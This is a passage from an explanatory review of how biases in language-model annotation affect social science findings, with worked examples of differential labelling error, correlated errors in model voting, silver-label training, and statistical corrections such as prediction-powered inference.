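Without a profile, the models rated politeness too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for the annotators. Adding a profile usually raised the ratings, which brought them closer to the annotators' ratings. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed. Most of the benefit came from correcting the models' low ratings overall, which a researcher could do without naming a group.

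A fairer test of demographic prompting would therefore first correct the model's average rating, then check whether adding a profile improves the results further. The role of instruction tuning is also still unclear. Comparisons between base and instruct versions of the same models suggest tuning as a plausible cause of the uneven effects, but the base models also started further from the annotators and had more room to improve.

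### When a model estimates a group better than its members do

Asking a model to play a member of a group is different from asking it what share of the group would choose a label. Amin and colleagues make the best case for the second approach. They point out that a human annotator who predicts other people's reactions is also estimating, so both people and models can be judged by how close they come to the group's true average.

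One study used 120 online comments, each of which at least 50 people from a given gender group had labelled as toxic or not. Separate human annotators and models then estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would call each comment toxic. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single human estimate for all three groups. For women, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

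A model can estimate a group's view more accurately than a few of its members can, because a small sample is noisy. Suppose 60% of women would call a comment toxic. One woman's label, scored as 0 or 1, estimates that share with an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The average of four women's labels has an expected squared error of 0.06, which is a typical error of about 24 percentage points. A model that always answers 45% is off by 15 points, a squared error of 0.0225. The average of women's labels has a lower expected squared error than the model only when it includes at least 11 women.

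This example also shows that matching four women is a low standard. It is useful if a project can afford only four, but it doesn't mean that the model estimates women's views precisely. The women's errors are also random, so they tend to cancel out over many comments, while a model's error doesn't cancel out if it is always 15 points too low.

The general formula for the expected squared error of an average of k estimates is

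bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

V is how much individual estimates vary, and γ is how strongly their errors are correlated. Extra annotators reduce only the last term. A model's estimates vary little from one run to the next, so it does well when k is small, but repeated runs help little. Mixing models from different companies reduced the error only modestly, and the mixtures were often worse than the best single model.

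In an older study, *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson compared GPT-4's safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations with those of 112 people. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the median annotator. But the dataset was too small to show whether GPT-4 agreed more with some demographic groups than others.

### Two sources of bias

Amin and colleagues divide the bias in an estimate into representation bias, which comes from a mistaken picture of who belongs to the group, and processing bias, which comes from turning that picture into an answer. Suppose an annotator estimates what share of migrants would call the man on Mill Street a hero. An annotator who knows only a few wealthy migrants may picture the wrong people, which is representation bias. Even with the right people in mind, the annotator may assume that they share a stricter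 idea of heroism than they actually do, which is processing bias.

The two errors can add up or cancel out. If each makes the estimate 10 percentage points too low, the total error is 20 points. The squared error is then 0.04, twice the sum of the separate squared errors (0.01 + 0.01). If one makes the estimate 10 points too high and the other makes it 10 points too low, the total error is zero.

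Amin and colleagues argue that representation bias and processing bias often reinforce each other in people, because someone's identity affects both whom they know and how they judge. In models, representation bias comes mainly from the original training text, while processing bias comes from later training and the prompt, so the two are less likely to skew judgments in the same direction. In the experiment, people were less accurate about the other gender's views, especially when women estimated men's views, while the model's accuracy varied less across groups.

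This explanation is plausible, but the experiments measured only the total bias, not how much came from each part. A comparison of models before and after their later training found that the variation in their estimates fell about tenfold, while their bias generally grew. That training could have changed both how the models represented a group and how they turned that representation into an answer.

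Adding definitions and examples to the prompt also changed the size of the bias and could reverse its direction. Letting models reason at length sometimes made their estimates worse, because they began to judge whether a comment met a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would call it toxic. Ni and colleagues saw a similar shift in DeepSeek-R1.

### Where the advantage runs out

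Amin and colleagues' best results are for gender, where the POPQUORN studies found the smallest differences. If 62% of women and 58% of men call a comment toxic, a model that answers 60% for both is off by only two points for each group, even though its answers don't distinguish women from men. A model can therefore estimate each group's average well from its understanding of the comment alone.

To separate the two, Amin and colleagues also tested how well models predicted the difference between groups on each comment. Human estimates of the difference between men and non-binary people were significantly better than most models' estimates. This result is the most relevant to majority-viewpoint bias because it concerns a small group whose views differ from the majority's.

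Models' estimates were also less accurate for smaller or more specific groups. On the conversations that Movva and colleagues had used, the open model GPT-OSS 120B was less accurate about Black annotators than about White ones, and less accurate about combinations such as college-educated Black women than about broader groups. Human annotators from these groups are also the hardest to recruit, so projects are most likely to need the model for the groups it estimates least reliably.

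Amin and colleagues predict averages, and a model can get an average right while missing disagreement within the group. In the Reddit example, two of the four women found the comment inoffensive and one found it very offensive, but their average of 2.5 would also fit four women who all found it mildly offensive.

These results are consistent with the failures of demographic prompting. A model told to answer as a woman has to give one person's rating, while a model asked what percentage of women would call a comment toxic has to state a fact about a group. Amin and colleagues cite a finding by Meister and colleagues that models describe the distribution of a group's opinions better than they simulate it. However, no study covered here has compared the two kinds of request on the same texts, groups and models, and the kind of group may explain as much of the difference in results as the wording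 does.

A researcher who wants a group's view should therefore ask the model what share of the group's members would choose each label, and check the answer against labels from some of those members. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) use a small human sample to correct the estimates for several groups at once. They collect the most human labels for the groups on which the model is least accurate.

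## What happens when the labels are applied to a whole dataset

A bias too small to notice in a single label can still determine the result of a study that uses 100,000 labels. People often call this "compounding", a word that covers three different effects. First, random errors mostly cancel out in a large dataset, while a systematic error stays the same size. Second, a model trained on the labels can learn the error along with the task. Third, the labels can shape the text that later language models learn from, so that the bias reappears in those models. There is good evidence for the first effect, less for the second and very little for the third.

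### Why more texts don't remove a lean

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of news stories about migrants portray them as heroes. What the model's labels show depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of hero stories that the model labels "hero". Specificity is the share of all other stories that it correctly leaves without that label. Then

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

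If the true share of hero stories is 10%, and the model's sensitivity is 0.60 and its specificity is 0.98, the observed share is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 7.8%. The first term counts the hero stories that the model finds, and the second counts its false alarms. The observed share is too low because the model misses four in ten hero stories and its false alarms only partly offset these misses.

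With 200 texts, the 95% confidence interval around 7.8% runs from 4.1% to 11.5%, which includes the true value of 10%. With 100,000 texts, it runs from 7.6% to 8.0% and excludes the true value. The estimate is 2.2 percentage points too low in both cases, because a larger sample narrows the interval without correcting the labels. From about 570 texts onwards, an interval centred on 7.8% no longer includes 10%. The researcher can't detect the error from the interval, which measures only random sampling variation and assumes that the labels are correct.

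The same model can also overcount a rare category, even when it misses many examples of it. If only 2% of the stories had heroes, it would label 3.2% of them as having heroes, because a 2% false-alarm rate on the other 98% would add more heroes than the model misses. With these error rates, the model overcounts any category with a true share below about 4.8% and undercounts any category above it.

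Real error rates can be much higher than in this example. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, tested language models on tweets by American legislators that people had labelled civil or uncivil. The best model, GPT-5.5-mini with worked examples in its prompt, missed 47% of the uncivil tweets and wrongly flagged 16% of the civil ones. If 10% of a collection were uncivil, a model with those error rates would label about 20% of it uncivil.

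### When the errors follow the group

Many studies compare groups instead of estimating a single share. If the model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, the comparison shrinks by a fixed factor:

observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the rates from the first example, the factor is 0.58. If newspapers portray migrants as heroes in 20% of stories in one country and 10% in another, the labels will show a gap of 5.8 points instead of 10. The researcher underestimates the difference but still gets its direction right. A model whose error rates are the same in both countries can't create a difference where none exists.

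Differential error, meaning labelling error whose rate depends on who wrote the text or whom it describes, can create a difference between groups that isn't in the texts. Suppose 30% of stories about citizens and 30% of stories about migrants portray them as heroes. The model recognises 80% of the heroic citizens but only 60% of the heroic migrants, and in both groups it wrongly finds a hero in 5% of the other stories (a specificity of 0.95). The labels will show heroes in 27.5% of the stories about citizens and 21.5% of those about migrants, a six-point gap that comes entirely from the model. With 200 stories per group, the researcher couldn't distinguish the gap from chance. With 100,000 per group, the 95% interval would run from 5.6 to 6.4 points, and the researcher could easily mistake the model's error for a real difference in press coverage.

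In an early study, *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) found errors of this kind in interview research. They used 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts described their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews. The models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 2, are long outdated. For each of 19 themes, the researchers checked whether a model's errors were related to the interviewee's refugee status, gender, education and other characteristics. They found such a relationship for many themes, but for only one when they used small models trained on the sociologists' coding.

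In the sociologists' coding, refugees were more likely than hosts to have low educational ambitions for their children. A researcher relying on GPT-3.5's labels would have found no such difference. The labels suggested instead that parents had lower ambitions for sons, which the sociologists' coding did not support.

In this study, the models applied most themes too often, including very rare ones, rather than favouring the common answer. The formula would predict this for a model with frequent false alarms. But the models overapplied some themes more than others. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, whereas GPT-3.5 found them about 3 times as often. Ashwin and colleagues suggest that preconceptions from the training text affect how models label. A secular assumption learned from mostly Western text could explain the result, but so could a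 prompt that defined secular aspirations too loosely.

High labelling accuracy offers little protection against biased results. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patient records to test whether a new drug caused more side effects than an older one. It set the true effect at 1.0 on a logarithmic scale and had three hypothetical annotators label the records.

| How the annotator errs | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
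|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug, 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator's labels gave the closest estimate of how safe the drug was. The other two annotators were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

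### How often the conclusions change

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of real models. They had 18 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families label the texts in 37 tasks from published social science datasets, using several reasonable prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and once with the model's labels. They counted a conclusion from the model's labels as wrong if it didn't match the one from the human labels, either on whether there was a statistically significant difference or on its direction.

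GPT-4o had the lowest error rate of the 18 models, at 31%. Its labels produced a significant difference 26% of the time when the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The overall rate gives equal weight to these two kinds of hypothesis. The smallest models' error rates reached 50%.

These figures partly reflect the strictness of the test. A result just short of significance with human labels could become significant with different but equally good labels, and wrong conclusions were most frequent near that threshold. But random noise can't explain all the false differences. When Baumann and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones, only 8% of the tests where no difference existed showed one. On some tasks, models also led to more wrong conclusions than simulated annotators with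 the same F1 score but random errors. Both results suggest that many of the models' errors differed between the groups being compared.

A researcher can't rely on a good score or a clear codebook to prevent wrong conclusions. Some combinations of model, prompt and task had F1 scores of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions roughly half the time. The error rate was also unrelated to how well human annotators agreed on a task. However, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so their results provide little evidence about contested texts.

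Because researchers can choose the model and prompt, they can also easily manipulate results on purpose. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one tested combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it.

Yang and Wang found such a reversal in a study of Russian state television. In the original study, crowdworkers recorded whom each item of economic news credited or blamed, and their labels showed that the broadcaster mentioned Russian officials more often in good news than in bad. Yang and Wang repeated the labelling with eight models. Some reproduced the result, but Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B produced the opposite, with officials more likely to be blamed for bad news than credited with good. The choice of model can therefore reverse a study's finding about propaganda,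 though the comparison doesn't establish which labels were right, since the crowdworkers' could also be wrong.

The problem persists in newer models. In the study of legislators' tweets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera estimated how much more often Republicans were uncivil than Democrats, after accounting for gender and chamber of Congress. The estimate was negative with human labels but positive with all ten combinations of model and prompt, which used models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4. It was significantly positive in eight of the ten, and one combination overestimated the gap by 23 percentage points. A researcher who repeated the analysis with a second or third language model would have taken the models' agreement as confirmation.

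These errors may be related to the more negative labels that older models gave to right-wing politicians, but they could also come from differences in each party's topics or vocabulary. They do not show that the models adopted a majority opinion.

On other tasks, models err in different directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a lenient annotator that makes an online community look safer than it is, and another that assigns neutral labels too often, which makes public opinion look less polarised than it is. If a project switches models halfway through, the resulting shift in labels can be mistaken for a real change in what the project is measuring.

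### When another model learns from the labels

Running a large language model over millions of texts is expensive, so developers often have it label a few thousand and then train a smaller, cheaper model on those labels. These are called silver labels, as opposed to the gold labels that people make. The smaller model may copy the larger model's errors and may also exaggerate patterns in the labels.

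Researchers knew about exaggeration before language models did this work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a system that looked at a photograph and named the activity, the person doing it and the objects involved. For each activity, they measured bias towards women as

bias = images with a woman in the role ÷ images with a woman or a man in the role

In the human-labelled training images, women did about 66% of the cooking. On new images, the trained system put a woman in that role 84% of the time. The difference of 0.18 is the bias amplification for cooking. Zhao and colleagues calculated an overall figure by averaging the increases for whichever gender was more common in each activity in the training data. The average increase was 0.050 across all activities and 0.072 for those that were already the most lopsided.

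The likely reason is that the system guesses the usual gender every time a photograph leaves the person's gender unclear, just as guessing the usual role turned 70 victims and 30 heroes into 100 victims. The measure works equally well for story roles. If migrants make up 60% of the characters labelled "threat" in the training data and 75% of those a model labels "threat" in similar new articles, the amplification is 0.15. But the measure compares the model's labels with its training labels, not with the truth, so a model that exactly reproduced an unfair 60% would score zero.

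In *Under the Surface*, Das and colleagues looked for the same effect by training RoBERTa, a small older model, on silver labels, which are labels produced by language models. They gave RoBERTa a separate output for each simulated annotator. On datasets about sentiment and moral beliefs, the imbalance between labels grew after training. They conclude that training on model labels amplifies majority opinions and sometimes leaves out minority opinions entirely.

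The result is plausible, but a growing imbalance in label totals shows only a lean towards common categories, not that the classifier suppressed the minority's label on particular texts. Some of the growth may also come from training a classifier rather than from the source of its labels, since amplification occurred in 2017 with labels made by people.

A more recent experiment, in *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (Verma, Lüking and colleagues, 2026), had three open models mark which sentences in scientific papers make a claim, then trained small "student" models on their answers. These aren't social labels, but the experiment clearly shows how a teacher's errors pass to its student. Gemma 4 31B found 96% of the true claims, but only 77% of the sentences it marked were claims. Its student's figures were almost the same, at 95% and 78%. Qwen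 3.6 27B was stricter, and its student found only 71% of the claims, though 95% of the sentences it marked were right. On a test set where people had found 113 claims, those rates imply that Gemma's student would mark about 138 sentences as claims and Qwen's about 84.

A student can also improve on its teacher. Verma and colleagues trained another small model on the majority vote of the three language models. The student mislabelled 26 of the 294 test sentences, compared with 30 for the vote. It corrected 13 of the vote's errors and added 9 of its own. It also did better than a model trained on the few human labels available. Training tends to smooth out erratic mistakes because they have no pattern for the student to learn, but the student can learn a consistent bias. This student still missed far more claims in abstracts and conclusions than in results sections, as its teacher had.

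Inherited errors are easy to overlook if developers also test the student on silver labels. Such a test would have counted the 17 inherited errors as correct and the 13 corrections as mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar distortion when one language model grades another. The grader overestimated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underestimated stronger ones.

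### When a vote among models helps

Having several models vote reduces the effect of any one model's bias if their errors are independent. Suppose each model mislabels 20% of the texts. A majority vote of three is wrong only when at least two models mislabel the same text, which happens 10.4% of the time. With five models, the rate falls to 5.8%. But if all the models mislabel the same texts, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, however many models take part.

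Most cases lie in between. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting on competition mathematics, uses a standard formula for how many independent votes a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of votes, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes count as about 2.6 independent ones. Each further vote adds less, and the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3 here. At that correlation, the 19 models that rated African American English unprofessional would count as only about three independent votes.

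Voting can also make a shared lean worse, because it amplifies whichever label the models are more likely to give. Suppose each model has a 60% chance of labelling a migrant rescuer a threat. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, a majority vote of three models labels him a threat 65% of the time, and a vote of 15 models does so 79% of the time.

Voting therefore helps less when the models make the same errors, and on many tasks they do. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera took pairs of language models and divided the number of texts that both mislabelled by the number that at least one did. Independent errors would have given about 0.13 for incivility in tweets and 0.12 for political threats in newspaper articles. The actual averages were 0.52 and 0.63. Five language models, including GPT-5.5, all missed the same 40% of the articles that human coders said conveyed a threat. A small RoBERTa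 model trained on human labels recognised more than half of those missed articles, but the other five would have outvoted it.

Choosing better models from different companies may not help much. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to voting because weaker models' votes counted equally.

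Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and hand-labelled a quarter of the pairs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. The true figure may be lower, because a human rating that is too high or too low makes every model appear to err in the same direction. Some of the shared errors on the tweets and the threats may likewise be mistakes in the reference labels or texts with no clear answer.

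Shared judgments also matter outside research, for example in hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been a poor match for the job, so that even perfect screeners would have rejected them. But an applicant whom the models consistently undervalue can't avoid the error by applying to another firm.

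Voting worked better for Verma and colleagues because their models erred in different directions. Gemma marked too many sentences and Qwen too few, so the third model could often break the tie. All three were wrong on only 4 of the 294 sentences. The vote still made 30 errors, because two wrong models can outvote a correct one, and its F1 score of 0.864 was only slightly higher than Gemma's 0.854.

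Models can share many errors even when switching between them reverses a finding. Suppose two models each mislabel 30% of the texts, and half of the texts mislabeled by at least one model are mislabeled by both. They then share errors on 20% of the texts and disagree on another 20%. Disagreement on that many texts can change a result, and there are still too many shared errors for a vote among models to be reliable.

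### Labels that return in training data

Model labels can reach later language models by several routes. Developers may train on them directly, use them to select training texts for quality, or collect web pages that other people wrote or sorted with a model's help. If each generation exaggerated the bias of the last, rare labels and minority readings could gradually disappear. Das and colleagues describe an "artificial data ecosystem" of this kind and warn that it could amplify stereotypes and erode diversity. They cite 2023 research on models that no longer reflect the true distribution of their data after training on their own output. But they present the full cycle as a risk and did not test it. Their experiment, like the one on scientific claims, stopped after a single step from teacher to student.

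A simple calculation shows what such a cycle could do. Suppose the true share of hero stories is 10%, and the cycle starts with the model that finds 60% of them and has a 2% false-alarm rate. Each new model learns from the previous model's labels and makes errors at the same rates relative to those labels.

| Share labelled "hero" | Trained only on the last model's labels | Trained half on human labels |
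|---|---|---|
| First model | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Second model | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Third model | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| After many rounds | 4.8% | 6.9% |

Without human labels, the share falls by more than half and levels off above zero. With fresh human labels in every round, most of the damage occurs in the first round. The outcome depends entirely on the assumption that every student adds errors at the same rate, but the student in the scientific-claims experiment made slightly fewer errors than its teacher. A cycle could therefore worsen a bias, leave it unchanged or reduce part of it. To find out which, researchers would need to train several generations in a row, test each on the same human-labelled texts, and compare them with a series trained on human labels throughout.

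Filtering could have an effect even without any cycle of labels. Suppose 5% of a collection is in a non-standard dialect, and a quality filter keeps 90% of the standard texts but only 60% of the dialect ones. The dialect's share of the training data falls to 3.4%. Automatic filters tend to remove non-standard varieties, and one based on a language model's ratings of how professional a text sounds would probably remove a lot of African American English. It is reasonable to predict that a model trained on the remaining text would label the dialect's speakers less accurately, but testing this requires a separate experiment that trains the same model on filtered and unfiltered versions of one collection.

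## Checking and correcting labels with a human-coded sample

A modest number of human labels can reveal a model's bias and often correct its effect on a study's results. Having the model label more texts doesn't remove the bias. In an audit, people label a sample of the texts without seeing the model's answers, and the researcher compares the two sets of labels.

### Drawing the sample

Researchers auditing a model's labels should first decide whose judgment the labels are meant to record. They need trained coders who follow the codebook if they are studying how newspapers portray the man on Mill Street, but migrants if they are studying how migrants read such stories. They should decide this before they see the model's labels, or they may be tempted to choose annotators who agree with the model.

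The researcher then selects texts at random, with a known probability for each one. The simplest design gives every text the same probability. Choosing the most recent or the easiest texts doesn't work, because the model's error rates on them may not hold for the rest. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that hand-coding texts chosen for convenience also invalidates any later correction. The sample should exclude texts the researcher used to improve the prompt, since the model will probably do unusually well on those.

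A simple random sample works poorly for rare categories. Suppose 2% of 100,000 stories portray migrants as heroes, and the model finds 60% of these stories but wrongly labels 2% of the others "hero". A random sample of 500 stories will contain only about ten heroes. If the model finds six of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 31% to 83%, which is too wide to reliably distinguish a poor model from a good one. Overall accuracy is misleading too, because this model labels 97.2% of the stories correctly, but a model that never used the "hero" label would get 98% right.

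Researchers can find more heroes by sampling heavily from the stories most likely to contain them. The model in this example labels 3,160 stories "hero", of which 1,200 actually have one. If researchers draw 250 stories from those 3,160 and 250 from the other 96,840, the sample will contain about 97 heroes instead of ten. The model will have found about 95 of these and missed about 2.

These counts need to be weighted because each sampled story the model labeled "hero" represents about 13 stories, while each of the others represents about 387. Without weights, the model seems to have found 95 of 97 heroes, or 98%. With weights, the estimate is that it found about 1,200 heroes and missed about 775, which gives a sensitivity of 61%, close to the true 60%.

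This design measures false alarms well, but the estimate of missed heroes still depends on two stories. To find more missed heroes, the researcher needs another way to tell which stories are likely to contain them, such as a second model's labels or the first model's probabilities.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a clue of this kind, a risk score from separate safety software, to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. A post's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by its score, and a language model then labels the selected posts. The score is never used as a label, and weights remove its influence on the final estimate. For the same number of labels, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by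 views alone.

Relying too heavily on the score can widen the confidence interval. In a simulation, multiplying views by the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Multiplying views by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as multiplying by the score itself, because a few posts then carried very large weights.

### Comparing errors between groups

For a small group, an audit needs enough examples of each important category, not just enough texts. If a model correctly labels 80% of heroic citizens as heroes but only 60% of heroic migrants, an audit needs about 80 heroes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Finding them takes about 270 random stories per group if 30% of the stories have heroes, but about 4,000 if only 2% do.

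For each category, the researcher compares how often the model misses the label and how often it applies the label wrongly across groups. The researcher also checks which labels replace the right ones. If the model labels most of the heroic migrants it misses as threats, but most of the heroic citizens it misses as neutral figures, its errors may reflect a dominant narrative. Unlike a matched-pair audit, this comparison can't show that the person's group caused the errors, since real stories about migrants may differ from those about citizens in other ways.

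False alarms matter more when a category is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags will be mistakes.

### Separating the model's errors from the task's ambiguity

Some disagreements between the model and the reference labels arise because the text or the codebook is unclear. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose estimating how many by giving the model's instructions to two people who did not help create the reference labels, and measuring how often these people disagree with those labels.

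The method is for labels with an order, such as ratings from 1 to 4. It treats near misses of one step separately from larger errors, which usually do more damage. For each type,

error due to ambiguity = model's error rate × human error rate ÷ (human error rate + model's error rate)

The rest counts as the model's own error. If the model is one step off on 30% of texts and the people are one step off on 20%, the formula attributes 12 of the model's 30 percentage points of error to ambiguity (0.30 × 0.20/0.50) and the other 18 to the model.

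Xu and colleagues tried this on four education tasks, including rating the grammar of sentences written by language learners. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four, but the error due to ambiguity changed by less than 1%. Better prompts also left it largely unchanged. They conclude that better models and prompts reduce the model's own errors but can't remove ambiguity from the task.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the formula produces much of this stability. If a better model cut the error rate in the example from 30% to 25%, the part due to ambiguity would fall only from 12 to 11.1 points, and the model's own part from 18 to 13.9. As long as the model makes at least as many errors as people do, at least three quarters of any improvement will appear in the model's own part. The formula also uses only error rates, so it doesn't account for whether people and the model mislabel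 the same texts. The human error rates are uncertain too, because the main results come from two people who labelled 20 texts per task.

Story roles have no order, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. A researcher can still ask new coders to label the sample, then check whether the model's errors fall mostly on texts those coders disagree about. If they do, clarifying the codebook may help more than using a better model.

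A model can still be biased on ambiguous texts, because it can resolve most of them in the same direction. The researcher should therefore also compare the model's label distribution on these texts with the coders'.

### Deciding whether to use the labels

How accurate the labels need to be depends on their purpose. A company that uses them to remove posts or reject job applicants needs acceptable error rates for every group, because each mistake affects someone. A researcher who needs only a total can use much worse labels if they correct the total with a human-coded sample.

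It is best to set the limits before the audit. Pinterest starts publishing a measure internally only if the model's estimate is close enough to one based on the majority vote of three people, and it sets a separate tolerance for each policy. Reviewers then check a random part of each day's sample, in case the model or the content changes. But because the standard is a majority vote, these checks can't show whether the model misses a view that only a minority of reviewers hold.

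### Correcting a share with known error rates

If the researcher knows the model's error rates, the formula for the observed share can run in reverse:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the earlier example, the model labelled 7.8% of stories "hero", with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98. The corrected share is (0.078 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.058/0.58, or 10%.

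The correction assumes that the error rates apply to the texts being corrected. If error rates differ between groups, using their average can make a comparison worse. In the earlier example of differential error, the true share was 30% for both citizens and migrants, but the shares estimated from the labels were 27.5% and 21.5%, because the model had a sensitivity of 80% for citizens and 60% for migrants, with a specificity of 95% for both. Correcting both figures with the average sensitivity of 70% gives 34.6% and 25.4%, which widens the false gap from 6 points to about 9. Using each group's own sensitivity gives the correct 30% for both.

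Estimating separate rates requires many human labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes an evaluation in which an automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two conditions. Correcting each condition separately reduced the difference to 3.2 points, but the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7, too wide to support any conclusion.

The formula also gives a negative estimate when the observed share is lower than the false-alarm rate, for example when the observed share is 1.5% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such estimates with zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that if a model never assigns a label, its total for that label contains no information about the true share. All 100 short reports from earlier were labeled "victim", so no formula could recover the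 30 heroes from those labels.

For very rare categories, it may be better to correct only part of the dataset. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police crash reports, applies the correction only to a subset of reports in which the category is about a thousand times more common than in the full collection.

### Prediction-powered inference

A researcher can also correct the share directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, add the average error in the human-coded sample to the model's result for the whole collection:

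estimate = model's share in all texts + (human share in sample − model's share in sample)

Suppose the model labels 100,000 stories and finds a hero in 7.8% of them. People then label 1,000 of those stories, chosen at random, and find a hero in 100. The model found a hero in 78 of the same 1,000 stories, 60 of them correctly. The human share is 2.2 percentage points higher than the model's, so the estimate for the whole collection is 7.8% + 2.2% = 10.0%.

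The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of human label minus model label ÷ sample size + variance of model labels ÷ number of texts)

With "hero" coded as 1 and any other label as 0, the human label minus the model label is +1 for the 40 heroes the model missed, −1 for the 18 cases it wrongly labeled "hero", and 0 for everything else. The variance of these differences is 0.058 − 0.022², or 0.0575. The margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points, almost all of it from the small human sample. With the 1,000 human labels alone, the variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and the margin is 1.9 points. Reducing that to 1.5 points would take about 1,550 human labels, so the researcher needs about 550 fewer when using the model's labels as well.

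The model's labels help because they show whether the sample is typical. Suppose that by chance the 1,000 stories include 115 heroes, and the model finds 87. The human labels alone give an estimate of 11.5%. But the model found a higher share of heroes in the sample (8.7%) than in the whole collection (7.8%), which suggests that the sample has too many. Adding the gap between the human and model labels in the sample (11.5% − 8.7% = 2.8%) to the model's 7.8% gives a combined estimate of 10.6%, which is closer to the truth.

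The method needs no assumption about how accurate the model is or what kinds of errors it makes. But the human-coded texts must represent the whole collection, and the model must be independent of them. A researcher who adjusts the prompt until the model does well on the 1,000 stories breaks the second condition, because the model will then make smaller errors on those stories than on the rest.

If the model's labels are poor, this correction can be less precise than ignoring them. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a tuning parameter λ, which sets how much the model contributes:

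estimate = human share in sample + λ × (model's share in all texts − model's share in sample)

When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and when λ is 1, it is the same as the earlier estimate. The method sets λ from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible. In the example with 10% heroes, the best value is about 0.72. The table compares the methods on that example and on the same model applied to a collection with 2% heroes, with 1,000 human labels in each case.

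| Method | Margin with 10% heroes | Margin with 2% heroes |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample alone | ±1.9 points | ±0.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.5 points | ±1.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | ±1.4 points | ±0.8 points |

When heroes make up 2% of the data, the model's missed heroes and false alarms together outnumber the real heroes, so the untuned method does slightly worse than the human-coded sample alone.

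Researchers could instead use the same 1,000 labels to estimate the error rates for the sensitivity and specificity correction. With 10% heroes, this gives a margin of 2.2 points, worse than not using the model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a large random sample, this correction is always less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the model is perfect.

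They also tested the methods on people's choices between chatbot answers, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 and only about 40 to 50 human labels per test. The tuned method's 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while those from the error-rate correction averaged 76 to 96, almost the whole possible range. The error-rate correction is still useful when a separate, larger study of similar texts provides reliable error rates.

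### Design-based supervised learning

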